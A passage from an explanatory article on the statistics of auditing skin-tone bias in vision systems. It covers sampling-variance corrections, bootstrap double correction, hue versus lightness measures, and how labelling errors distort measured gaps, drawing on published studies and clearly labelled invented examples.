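Dividing by K − 1 leaves Σσ²/K, which is the average of the groups' sampling variances. Therefore

average observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

In the example with ten groups of 100 images and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, so its sampling variance is 9. The true variance between groups is zero, but the observed variance will average 9.

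The formula also shows how to correct the estimate. An auditor estimates each group's sampling variance as Y(1 − Y)/n, averages these variances and subtracts the average from the observed variance. If the difference is negative, the auditor reports zero. Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine medical studies use it to check whether the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain.

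A large real gap remains after the correction. The invented hospital classifier introduced earlier had accuracies of 90%, 85% and 66% in three groups of 100. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 15 from the between-group variance of 160 leaves 145, so the standard deviation between groups falls only from 12.7 percentage points to 12.1.

The correction estimates how much scores vary between groups, but it doesn't identify the worst-scoring group or the true max-min gap. It is also unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier gets all four images in a group right, the formula estimates a sampling variance of zero, as if the score of 100% were certain.

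An auditor who needs the max-min gap can test whether chance could explain it by randomly reassigning the skin-tone labels thousands of times, keeping the model's results and the group sizes fixed. If the real labels give a larger gap than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. When people contribute several images each, the auditor has to shuffle labels between people, so that all of a person's images get the same label.

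### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

Auditors often use the bootstrap to show the uncertainty in a gap. They draw a new sample from the test images, putting each image back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the gap, repeat the process many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrap resampling works for one group's accuracy but fails for differences between groups. The observed scores already include chance error, and resampling from them adds about as much again. In the example with ten unbiased groups of 100, the variance between groups averages about 9 in the original data and about 18 in the bootstrap samples. Subtracting the sampling variance once from the bootstrap figure still leaves about 9, although the true variance between groups is zero.

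A bootstrap interval for the max-min gap will exclude zero even when the model has no bias. In almost every resample, the best group's score is higher than the worst group's, so the gap is above zero.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both doses. For a group of n images with true accuracy μ, the variance of a resampled score is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is almost exactly twice the original sampling variance. They tested the "double-corrected" method on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. In some tests every group had a true accuracy of 80%, and in others the groups' true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of tests.

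| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different accuracies, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different accuracies, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated every group alike, the uncorrected intervals never contained the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

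The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. After the double correction, both intervals included zero. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people.

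An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a model is fair, as Lum and colleagues acknowledge. But if an audit overestimates a disparity, a developer may make the model less accurate for everyone by retraining it to remove a gap that doesn't exist.

### Do finer scales reveal more bias in bruise detection?

Bruises are harder to see on dark skin, and software that finds them in photographs could help document violence. *The Effect of Skin Tone Classification on Bias in Bruise Detection* examines how the choice of skin-tone categories affects an audit of such software. The researchers trained a detector on 11,766 images and labelled skin tone in six ways: ITA classes, the six Fitzpatrick types, two merged Fitzpatrick groups, the Monk scale, clusters based on lightness alone, and clusters based on all three CIELAB coordinates.

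The researchers compared groups by demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference. Both measures varied more under the Monk scale and the three-coordinate clusters, especially from medium to dark skin, than under the two Fitzpatrick groups and the lightness clusters. They conclude that finer scales reveal disparities that broader ones may hide.

Merging groups can never increase a max-min gap, so two merged Fitzpatrick groups can't show a larger gap than the six types on the same images. This is true whether the differences between the six types are real or due to chance.

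The Monk scale and the clusters don't divide people along the Fitzpatrick boundaries, so they could have shown a larger or smaller gap than the Fitzpatrick groups. But chance alone tends to produce a larger gap when there are more groups. Suppose the test set held about 1,765 images, or 15% of the total, the share that Aminfar and colleagues used for a similar task. If every image showed a bruise and the detector found 90% of bruises on every skin tone, the equal opportunity difference would average 1.1 percentage points with two groups of equal size, 4.4 with six and 7.0 with ten. Unequal groups and repeated photographs of the same bruise would raise these figures.

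The larger variation from medium to dark skin could reflect a real problem, since bruises have less contrast on such skin, but small groups would also produce it. Aminfar and colleagues' collection overrepresented light skin and had fewer images of dark skin. A gap that grows with finer categories doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Corrected variances or a comparison with shuffled labels could, because both account for the number and size of the groups.

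Aminfar and colleagues provide better evidence that bruise detectors miss more bruises on darker skin. They compared a detector trained on the original, unbalanced images with one trained on equal numbers of images of each skin tone. Balancing significantly reduced missed bruises for the intermediate, brown and dark groups, where the original detector had missed more. It also raised false or duplicate detections by 8 to 15 points in five of the six groups. The comparison uses the same skin-tone categories throughout, so the number of groups can't explain the result, although the repeated photographs make the statistical tests overstate its certainty.

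### Melanoma scores by Fitzpatrick type and Monk tone

*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* makes a more careful case for the Monk scale. Weir and colleagues used ADAE, a classifier that had won a 2020 melanoma-detection competition, to score images of 587 lesions from their 64 patients. A higher score means a higher estimated risk of melanoma. A dermatologist had just examined every patient, and suspicious lesions had already gone for biopsy, so the researchers assumed that the remaining lesions were benign and that a high score was therefore a likely false alarm.

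The researchers compared the scores of different skin-tone groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each group, a curve shows the share of lesions that score below each possible value, and the statistic is the largest vertical distance between two groups' curves. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if every score in one group is higher than every score in the other.

Scores were similar across the Fitzpatrick types except type VI, and across the Monk tones except 8 and 9. But the statistic rose much more steeply with distance on the Monk scale than on the Fitzpatrick. Weir and colleagues suggest that the Monk scale may be more sensitive to differences in classifier performance.

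The patients were chosen to cover the six Fitzpatrick types about equally, which gave 91 to 110 lesions per type. The Monk groups varied much more in size, from 131 lesions for tone 3 to 27 for tone 8, 11 for tone 9 and none for tone 10.

Smaller groups increase the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic even when the classifier ignores skin tone. For two groups of sizes n and m, its average value from chance alone is approximately

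0.87 × √(1/n + 1/m)

This gives a statistic between 0.12 and 0.13 for Fitzpatrick types, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the scale. On the Monk scale, the statistic averages about 0.17 for neighbouring tones and rises to nearly 0.3 for tones 1 and 9. Tones 8 and 9 appear in all the comparisons between the most distant tones, so chance alone would make the statistic rise with distance on the Monk scale but not on the Fitzpatrick scale.

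The variance formula leads to the same conclusion. Converting the scores of all 587 lesions to percentile ranks from 0 to 100 gives a variance of about 833. Dividing this variance by each group's size and averaging the results gives the variance that chance adds between group means. This is about 9 for the Fitzpatrick types and 21 for the Monk tones. Tones 8 and 9 account for more than half of the Monk figure.

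These figures still understate the noise because they are calculated as if the lesions were independent, but each patient contributed between 5 and 13 of them. The 11 lesions on tone 9 skin could have come from only one or two people, and even the 99 on type VI skin came from about ten.

The two scales also labelled different things. Each patient had one Fitzpatrick type, based on how their skin burns and tans, which applied to all their lesions. Raters chose a Monk tone separately for the skin around each lesion, so the same person could be tone 3 on the abdomen and tone 5 on a sun-exposed forearm. The Monk labels therefore also reflect body site and sun exposure, which can change how a mole looks. Some of the Monk scale's apparent sensitivity may come from labelling each site, and a Fitzpatrick-style colour label for each site might have shown the same advantage.

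The Monk scale may still have a real advantage. Suppose the classifier gave false alarms only on very dark skin, and all 38 lesions with tones 8 and 9 belonged to patients of type VI. The Fitzpatrick scale would group them with 61 unaffected lesions and weaken the signal, as wide groups do in the invented example. The higher scores in tones 8 and 9 and the difference in type VI both fit this explanation.

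Weir and colleagues published their data, so others can test the explanations. They could shuffle the Monk labels between patients, or give each patient a single Monk tone, and see whether the Monk scale still separates the scores better. Neither check would show whether ADAE misses more melanomas on dark skin, because the study included only lesions presumed benign.

### When a small group shows no gap

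Small groups can hide a real gap as well as create a false one. *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling* (2026) tested software that recognises eight kinds of skin feature, such as pigment spots, in photographs. The researchers found no significant difference between people with dark skin and everyone else for any feature. But the dark-skinned group had only 28 to 47 cases per feature, and 93.5% of the people in the dataset were Caucasian. The researchers warn that this result doesn't confirm that no disparity exists.

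Suppose a model is right for 70% of people with dark skin and 80% of everyone else. If an audit includes 40 dark-skinned people, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this ten-point gap less than a third of the time. If the audit makes eight comparisons and uses the usual stricter threshold, the test would detect the gap about one time in ten.

Even merged groups can still be too small. Parikh tested on 108 images of darker skin and 324 of lighter skin, with an overall accuracy of 78%. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between groups of these sizes extends about 9 points either way, so the true gap could be substantial even if the observed difference were zero.

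The auditor can plan for this before collecting images. If a model's accuracy is around 90%, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 140 independent people in each group, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 860. A dataset that mirrors a mostly light-skinned population would have to be very large to include that many people with the darkest tones. Recruiting more people with dark skin is usually cheaper.

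### Replacing groups with a curve

Auditors can avoid choosing groups by plotting the error rate against a continuous measure of skin tone, such as L* or ITA. The plot places people just either side of a category boundary close together and preserves the differences between people within a category. The analysis can also use the order of skin tones, which a max-min gap leaves out.

The simplest curve is a straight line. In the unbiased example with 1,000 images spread evenly over ten tones, the gap between the best and worst tones averages 9.2 points. If the auditor fits a straight line to the same results, the predicted difference between tones 1 and 10 averages 2.4 points in either direction. This estimate is less noisy because it uses all 1,000 images to estimate a single slope.

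But a straight line fits well only if accuracy changes steadily across the whole range. In the other invented example, accuracy stays at 95% up to tone 7 and then drops to 80%. A straight line would run from 98% at tone 1 to 87% at tone 10. It would show a gradual decline among the light tones, where accuracy is constant, and overstate accuracy at tone 10.

A spline avoids this by smoothly joining several short curves, so the error rate can stay flat in one part of the range and rise in another. This flexibility requires more data, and the chart needs a shaded band showing the uncertainty at each point. The auditor also needs a reliable measurement of each person's skin tone and a model that accounts for several images or measurements from the same person.

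Martin and colleagues used this approach to study pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. They tested five models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, comparing 11,018 readings with blood samples from 903 patients. Earlier simulations had indicated that about 900 patients would be enough to detect a 1.5-point change in average error across much of the skin-tone range. The researchers took four skin readings per patient, which kept the typical standard error of a patient's ITA to 3°.

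They fitted splines for ITA and allowed for repeated readings from the same patient. To summarise the curves, they compared a patient at −44°, the median of their dark class, with one at 46°, the median of their two lightest classes combined. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for the darker-skinned patient.

That small shift had a large effect on missed cases. When the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for the darker-skinned patient, depending on the device. False alarms became less common with darker skin. The standard measure of overall error showed no clear pattern, so the bias found depended on the performance measure even without skin-tone categories.

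An auditor who uses a curve must still choose which points to compare, and a limit on the curve's slope can be too lenient. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration would accept a 1.5-point change in average error across 100° of ITA. That is at the upper end of what Martin and colleagues observed, and the devices they studied with shifts about that large missed far more cases in darker-skinned patients.

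The study could estimate error at the dark end because so many of its patients had dark skin. Most image collections have proportionally fewer dark-skinned people. Suppose the invented classifier has 140 test images for each of tones 1 to 7 but only 10, 6 and 4 for tones 8, 9 and 10. A straight line fitted to these 1,000 images predicts 94% accuracy at tone 10, but the true accuracy is 80%. The line's slope is wrong for the darkest tones because it is determined by the lighter tones, which make up most of the images.

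A spline can also be unreliable here. In the common "restricted" form, which Martin and colleagues used, the curve is straight beyond its outermost joins, which software often places near the 5th and 95th percentiles of the data. If only 1% of people have dark skin, the whole dark range lies beyond the last join, and the curve there is extrapolated much as a straight line would be. The uncertainty band can be misleadingly narrow because its calculation assumes that the curve is straight there.

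*Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* tested three networks that outline lesions and found that average ITA correlated only weakly with their performance, below 0.2 on most measures. Low contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin predicted errors much better. But most of the images showed Fitzpatrick types I and II, and the researchers warn that they had little power to detect differences on darker skin. The weak correlation is therefore little evidence of how the networks perform on skin with an ITA of −40°.

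Benčević and colleagues estimate that types V and VI make up less than 1% of MILK10k, another public collection of lesion images. An auditor who plots error against skin tone for such a collection can mark each patient's ITA along the horizontal axis and end the curve where the marks stop.

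## What a light-to-dark scale cannot detect

A curve fitted to L* or ITA avoids category boundaries, but it still places everyone on a single line from light to dark. Two people at the same point on that line can have visibly different skin. Skin gets its colour from several pigments, including melanin, carotene and the haemoglobin in blood, and the mixture varies from person to person and with age. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) cites research in which Asian skin became darker and yellower with age, while Caucasian skin became darker and redder.

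The hue angle describes where a colour lies between red and yellow:

h* = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

An angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow. Most skin lies between the two. Here are invented readings from two people:

| | L* | a* | b* | ITA | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 65 | 10 | 18 | 40° | 61° |
| Second person | 65 | 16 | 18 | 40° | 48° |

Two people can have the same L* and ITA even when one has redder skin and the colour difference (ΔE) between them is 6, which is larger than the typical difference between one person's two temples. Human labels don't solve this problem either, because ratings on light-to-dark scales respond only weakly to hue.

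The hue angle also misses differences in chroma, or strength of colour, which is measured as the distance from grey, √(a*² + b*²). Patches at (60, 12, 18) and (60, 18, 26) have hue angles of 56° and 55°, although they differ in chroma and are 10 units apart.

### Hue in two collections of faces

Thong and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use hue angle in a fairness audit of vision models. They paired it with L* instead of ITA, because ITA and hue angle both depend on b*. Using thresholds from skin research, they classified skin as light if L* was above 60 and dark otherwise, and as yellow if the hue angle was above 55° and red otherwise.

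Their program grouped the skin pixels in each photograph into five clusters, discarded the two darkest to avoid shadows and facial hair, and averaged the other three. They applied it to CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images) and FFHQ (70,000), two collections that researchers often use to train face models.

| | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light and yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
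| Dark and red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

FFHQ is the more balanced collection by lightness alone, with 34% dark faces compared with 26% in the other, but it has a smaller share of dark-yellow faces. Two image generators trained on FFHQ reproduced its imbalance toward red skin, which appeared in 82% and 83% of their pictures.

Some of the difference in hue may come from cameras and lighting. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) reports an average hue angle of 50° for CelebAMask-HQ, 43° for FFHQ, and 58° for the Chicago Face Database, whose photographers controlled the conditions. A pink tint that raised the first person's a* from 10 to 15 would lower their hue angle from 61° to 50° and move them from yellow to red.

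### Which face a cropping program keeps

Thong and colleagues used the Chicago photographs to test Twitter's cropping program, which chose the part of a picture to show in a thumbnail. They stacked two faces in one image, recorded which one the program kept, and repeated this for 22,500 pairs drawn from 739 faces. They then gave each face an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. If two faces have ratings R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the program keeps the first is

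1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

Light faces had an average rating about 76 points higher than dark faces, which implies a 60.73% chance of keeping a light face over a dark one. Red faces averaged about 58 points higher than yellow faces, which implies a 58.25% chance of keeping a red face over a yellow one.

Light-red faces had the highest ratings and dark-yellow faces the lowest. All the differences between the four groups were statistically significant except the one between light-yellow and dark-red. Ratings therefore varied with hue among both light and dark faces, which an audit of lightness alone would have missed.

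Most of the Asian people in the database had skin on the yellow side of the threshold, so the program may have been responding to hair or facial features rather than to hue itself.

### Face verification in four colour groups

A face verification model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Thong and colleagues tested three such models on 1,000 pairs from a standard collection, half of them matching. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

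| Model | Light | Dark | Light-red | Light-yellow | Dark-red | Dark-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.52 | 94.39 | 96.12 | 94.82 | 92.55 | 96.77 |
| FaceNet | 94.55 | 94.04 | 95.61 | 93.30 | 93.17 | 95.16 |
| Dlib | 94.41 | 93.68 | 94.83 | 93.90 | 94.41 | 92.74 |

ArcFace's gap is 1.1 points between light and dark skin, but 4.2 points across the four groups that combine lightness and hue. Measuring lightness alone therefore seems to miss a disparity related to hue.

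The groups are probably too small to support that conclusion. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but we can infer them from the percentages. All twelve scores for the combined groups correspond to whole numbers of pairs, to within 0.01 points, if there were 387 light-red pairs, 328 light-yellow, 161 dark-red and 124 dark-yellow, for a total of 1,000. If so, one pair changes the dark-yellow score by 0.8 points.

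ArcFace would then have made 4 mistakes on 124 dark-yellow pairs and 12 on 161 dark-red pairs. The 4.2-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and even that overstates the evidence, because these are the best and worst of four groups. If ArcFace were equally accurate on every group, chance would still produce an average gap of about 3 points between the best and worst groups, and about 1.2 points between light and dark.

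The other models show no consistent pattern. Dark-yellow was ArcFace's best group but Dlib's worst, and the two models' scores for it differ by only five pairs on the inferred counts.

The same counts suggest a misprint in the paper's ArcFace figures. By those counts, ArcFace scored 95.07% on red skin and 95.35% on yellow, but the paper lists 95.36% for red and 95.07% for yellow. If the paper swapped the two figures, its claim that all three models did better on red skin holds only for FaceNet and Dlib. Those two models' advantage on red skin, about 1.1 points, could also be due to chance.

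Thong and colleagues don't explain how they assigned a single skin colour to a pair of photographs, although half the pairs showed two different people.

### Changing the colour of the same face

Their last experiment provides stronger evidence because it compared each face with an edited version of itself. They rebuilt the 30,000 CelebAMask-HQ faces with an image generator, then made every face lighter, darker, redder or yellower. Changing the lightness left the hue angle about the same, and vice versa. They ran the pictures through commercial programs from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, and one publicly available model.

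Skin hue had little effect on how accurately the programs classified gender, while lightness had a larger effect. When men's skin became lighter, Amazon's program misclassified more of them as women, and its accuracy on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7%.

The results for smile detection were different. The table shows how often two of the programs correctly recognised that a person was not smiling.

| Program | Before the change | Lighter | Darker | Redder | Yellower |
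|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 93.7% | 91.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft | 80.8% | 76.4% | 86.1% | 69.8% | 87.2% |

Both programs falsely detected many more smiles when skin was made redder. Roughly half of the 30,000 people were not smiling, a group too large for chance to explain an 11-point drop. An audit that varied only lightness would have found a much smaller problem, although edits to hue and lightness have no common unit for comparing their sizes.

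The generator may have changed more than skin colour. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding a face sometimes altered the background or the direction of the eyes. They therefore compared the edited faces with rebuilt ones instead of the originals, but the colour edit itself could have introduced further changes. If redder faces in the generator's training data smiled more often, making a face redder might also have made it smile slightly more. Shifting a* and b* directly in the skin pixels would test this, because it doesn't change the shape of the face.

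### Apparent and true skin colour

All these experiments concern apparent skin colour, which is affected by lighting, the camera, make-up and blushing. Measuring true skin colour, which excludes those effects, usually takes a device held against the skin.

Apparent colour is the right measure for testing whether a model fails on pictures in which skin looks dark or red, since the model receives only the picture. Testing whether a product works for dark-skinned people requires true colour, or at least a label that stays the same in every photograph of a person. Otherwise a dark-skinned person in an overexposed photograph counts as light. Thong and colleagues add that true colour matters more in dermatology, where it affects diagnosis and treatment.

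The brightness of a photograph affects hue angle less than it affects lightness. If the light on the first person in the invented example fell by half and the camera didn't compensate, a* and b* would both fall to about 79% of their original values. Their ratio wouldn't change, so the hue angle would stay at 61°. But L* would fall from 65 to 48, and ITA from 40° to −7°.

Thong and colleagues found the same pattern when they relit faces with software. L* changed by up to 6 points while hue angle remained stable. But they varied only the direction and strength of the light. A coloured lamp would change a* and b* by different amounts and shift the hue.

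### FHIBE's six swatches

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) records each person's natural skin tone and their apparent tone in each image. People reported both themselves, choosing from the same six swatches. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people, all of whom consented to the use of their images. Xiang and Thong, who both worked on FHIBE, had recommended measuring hue two years earlier.

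The swatches hardly allow for differences in hue. Converting their published colour values to CIELAB gives these results:

| Fitzpatrick label | L* | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|
| VI | 35 | 55° |
| V | 47 | 64° |
| IV | 57 | 67° |
| III | 63 | 73° |
| II | 69 | 72° |
| I | 74 | 79° |

The scale gives each level of lightness only one hue, and its three light swatches are well on the yellow side of the 55° threshold. Someone with light, reddish skin has no close match, although light-red was the largest group in both of the older collections. The labels for apparent tone are also unreliable. Xiang and colleagues compared them with their own specialists' labels and found agreement scores of 0.53 and 0.48 for two data suppliers, where 1 is perfect. No other attribute in the comparison scored as low.

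Results don't always favour light skin. At a setting that allows one false match in a thousand, ArcFace recognised 98% of matching pairs for type VI, the darkest skin, and 83% for type I, the lightest, though only 69 people had type I skin. Programs that find people in pictures also did slightly better on dark skin in FHIBE, but slightly better on light skin in FACET. For one program, the FHIBE difference was not significant in images that showed most of the body, so poses and hidden limbs may explain much of it.

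Xiang and colleagues also report much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either alone. Skin tone alone may therefore miss something that varies with ancestry, but the combined groups are smaller and more numerous, which increases gaps by chance. An auditor could test whether hue plays a part by measuring it from the photographs, since FHIBE includes outlines of the skin.

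### Hue in generated images

Only apparent skin colour can be measured in generated faces. Wilson and colleagues applied Thong's method to three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. With each version, they generated 50 pictures of "a person" and 50 for each of 93 stigmatised identities, such as having a criminal record or a particular illness. All prompts asked for daylight and a neutral background.

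| Prompt | Version | L* | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1.5 | 66.8 | 48° |
| A person | 2.1 | 58.1 | 47° |
| A person | XL | 58.3 | 55° |
| Five kinds of drug use (average) | XL | 57.5 | 45° |

From version 2.1 to XL, the lightness of the skin in pictures of "a person" barely changed, but its hue moved 8° towards yellow. An audit that measured only lightness would have missed this shift. But the average hue for the stigmatised identities also moved 7° towards yellow, so XL may simply use warmer colours in all its pictures.

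Comparing prompts within XL avoids that problem. The people in its drug-use pictures were almost as light-skinned as those in its pictures of "a person", but their skin hue was 10° redder. The redness could reflect a stereotype that people who use drugs have flushed or damaged skin. Lu likewise found that other words in a prompt affected skin tone, even when the prompt specified one.

Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people with yellower skin face more discrimination, and they treat XL's shift away from red as a stronger association with stigma. The drug-use pictures don't fit that interpretation, because they are redder than the neutral ones. The paper's headline figure of "23.76% less red" is the percentage increase in an angle, from 41.7° to 51.6°, which is also hard to interpret because doubling the angle doesn't halve the redness.

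More recent audits have collected similar measurements but made less use of hue. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer generators with 150 prompts naming occupations, places or surnames. Among the faces that a classifier labelled Black, average L* was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Counting faces by race would have missed this difference. Mucher and colleagues also measured hue but used it only to calculate how varied the colours were. They set aside bias in undertone because policymakers may not yet consider it important.

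In Balestri's audit of Google's and OpenAI's generators, a difference in hue may have been recorded as a difference in lightness. Women's faces matched darker tones than men's on average, but the generators often gave women blush and warm make-up. Because Balestri matched faces to swatches by their full CIELAB colour, added redness could move a face to a darker tone. This could also exaggerate the difference in skin tone between the two companies' generators, since 94% of the faces from Google's looked female, compared with 29% from OpenAI's. Reporting L* and hue angle separately for women and men would show how much of the difference was in lightness.

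## How labelling errors shrink a gap or attribute it to the wrong trait

Human labellers and software both put some people in the wrong skin-tone group. If these errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, they mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. But a badly exposed photograph can cause both a wrong label and a wrong answer from the model, and then the measured gap can grow, vanish or reverse. Poor measurements of skin tone can also lead an auditor to attribute a gap to race when skin tone causes it.

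### Errors that shrink the gap

Suppose a model is right for 90% of light-skinned people and 80% of dark-skinned people, a gap of 10 points. The auditor has only the labels, some of which are wrong. Let p be the share of people labelled light who really have light skin, and q the share of people labelled dark who really have dark skin. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the accuracy for each label is a weighted average of the two true accuracies:

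accuracy for the "light" label = p × (true light accuracy) + (1 − p) × (true dark accuracy)

accuracy for the "dark" label = (1 − q) × (true light accuracy) + q × (true dark accuracy)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

If 20% of the people labelled light have dark skin and 10% of those labelled dark have light skin, then p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, and the auditor measures 0.7 of the true gap, or 7 points instead of 10. With more than two groups, such errors can't increase the max-min gap except by chance, for the same reason that merging groups can't.

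Even a low rate of labelling errors can shrink the measured gap considerably when few people in the dataset have dark skin. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people have light skin, and a labeller mistakes 5% of them for dark-skinned and 10% of the dark-skinned people for light-skinned. The labeller classifies 94.5% of people correctly. But the group labelled "dark" contains 90 people with dark skin and 45 with light skin, so only 67% of it is dark-skinned. About 99% of the group labelled "light" is light-skinned. An audit using these labels would measure a true 10-point gap as about 6.6 points.

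The formula also suggests how much a change of scale could matter. With dark skin defined as an ITA below −30°, q among Lipnick and colleagues' participants was 0.51 for the Fitzpatrick chart and 0.77 for Monk tones 8 to 10. Since p can't exceed 1, a 10-point gap between people on either side of −30° would appear as at most 5.1 points with the Fitzpatrick chart and 7.7 with the Monk scale. These limits are rough, because people close to −30° are the easiest to misclassify, and a model's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy on the rest of their group.

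An auditor can estimate p and q by measuring some of the people with a colorimeter, and then reverse the calculation. If the observed gap is 7 points, give or take 4, dividing by 0.7 gives a true gap of 10 points, give or take nearly 6. The correction removes the shrinkage but widens the margin of error, and errors in p and q widen it further.

### When a bad photograph causes both errors

The formula fails if the model does unusually badly on the mislabelled images. In the invented example below, a test set has 1,000 photographs of light-skinned people and 1,000 of dark-skinned people. The model is right on 900 of the light-skinned group and 800 of the dark-skinned group, so the true gap is 10 points in every row. The rows differ only in the labels and in which photographs the model gets wrong.

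| Mislabelled photographs | Accuracy on these | Accuracy for "light" | Accuracy for "dark" | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 200 from each group, at random | 90% and 80% | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| 200 underexposed photographs of light-skinned people | 60% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 20.8 points |
| 200 overexposed photographs of dark-skinned people | 60% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
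| 200 overexposed photographs of dark-skinned people | 40% | 81.7% | 90% | −8.3 points |

Underexposure makes light skin look dark, so some of the model's failures on light skin are counted in the dark group, which doubles the gap. Overexposure moves failures from the dark group to the light group. In the last row, it moves so many that the model seems to work better on dark skin.

Real photographs can produce both kinds of error. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes 150 mugshots of one African American person. Software mostly rated the person's skin as types I to III, because bright reflections covered the forehead, nose and cheeks. After colour correction, most ratings fell between III and V. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* reports that face recognition software is also more likely to mistake two people for one when both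 faces are underexposed or both are overexposed, probably because such pictures contain less information about the face.

Auditors of lending face a similar problem when they don't know applicants' race and guess it from where they live. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that wrong guesses can make a disparity look too large or too small, depending on how the errors relate to the lending decisions. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites a proof that if Black people are less likely than white people to receive a loan, weighting each applicant by the estimated probability of belonging to each race always underestimates the gap.

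### How race can stand in for skin tone

Howard and colleagues tested how accurately skin tone can be measured from photographs, and how errors in that measurement affect an audit. They work at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. In May 2019 they measured the skin of 345 volunteers with a colorimeter; 181 of the volunteers identified as Black or African American and 164 as White. They also photographed the volunteers with nine camera systems, and the laboratory already had photographs of them from the previous one to five years.

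The lightness (L*) of the same person's face varied across photographs by an average of 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers. The two groups' average lightness differed by only 13 units.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Each person had about 18 photographs, and the difference between the lightest and darkest of them is much larger than the typical variation. If the values follow a bell curve, a 38-unit range corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 or 11 units. A single photograph could still easily be off by almost as much as the difference between the groups.

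All these photographs were taken in one room with standard office lighting, so most of the variation came from the cameras. Lightness in the photographs correlated with the colorimeter readings at only 0.45. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Howard and colleagues used photographs from a single day and adjusted for the average lightness each camera produced. It reached 0.92 for photographs that a trained operator took with one webcam, after the researchers used a grey background in the photographs to correct the brightness.

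The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type, which explained 48% of the variation in colorimeter lightness. Self-reported race explained 72%, and type and race together explained 77%. Fitzpatrick type was related to lightness mainly because Black and White volunteers chose different types, and the relationship within each race was weak. An auditor who groups people by self-reported type could therefore be comparing races more than skin tones.

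Race predicted lightness so well partly because everyone in the analysis was Black or White. It would probably predict lightness less well in a more varied population, such as the San Francisco patients, among whom the ITA ranges of racial groups overlapped widely.

Howard and colleagues then simulated an audit of face recognition software, which computes a similarity score for two photographs. They gave each volunteer an invented score for a pair of photographs of that person. The score depended on gender, age, colorimeter lightness and random noise, but not on race. They fitted regressions that could also use race, and kept the combination of factors that best balanced accuracy against simplicity. They repeated this 1,000 times with each source of lightness data.

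| Lightness data | Runs that selected lightness | Runs that selected race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from various cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

With the photographs, nearly every analysis wrongly found that race affected the scores, and most found no effect of lightness. With the colorimeter, 16.5% of runs wrongly included race. That is about as low as this method can go, because its selection rule, the Akaike information criterion, keeps an irrelevant factor about 16% of the time by chance.

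Race replaced lightness because it was a better measure of lightness than the photographs were. Its correlation with the colorimeter readings was 0.85 (the square root of 0.72), compared with 0.45 for the photographs. Collecting more photographs of the same quality would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

The simulation shows that auditors can make this mistake, but not that any published audit did. Auditors could also make the opposite mistake and attribute errors to skin tone when face shape caused them. A precise skin reading might predict those errors better than a coarse race label, because skin colour, like face shape, varies with ancestry.

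### Two kinds of face recognition error

Researchers disagree about whether face recognition works better for some groups because of skin tone or because of other differences linked to race, such as face shape. Part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate false non-matches, where the software doesn't recognise that two photographs show the same person, from false matches, where it mistakes one person for another.

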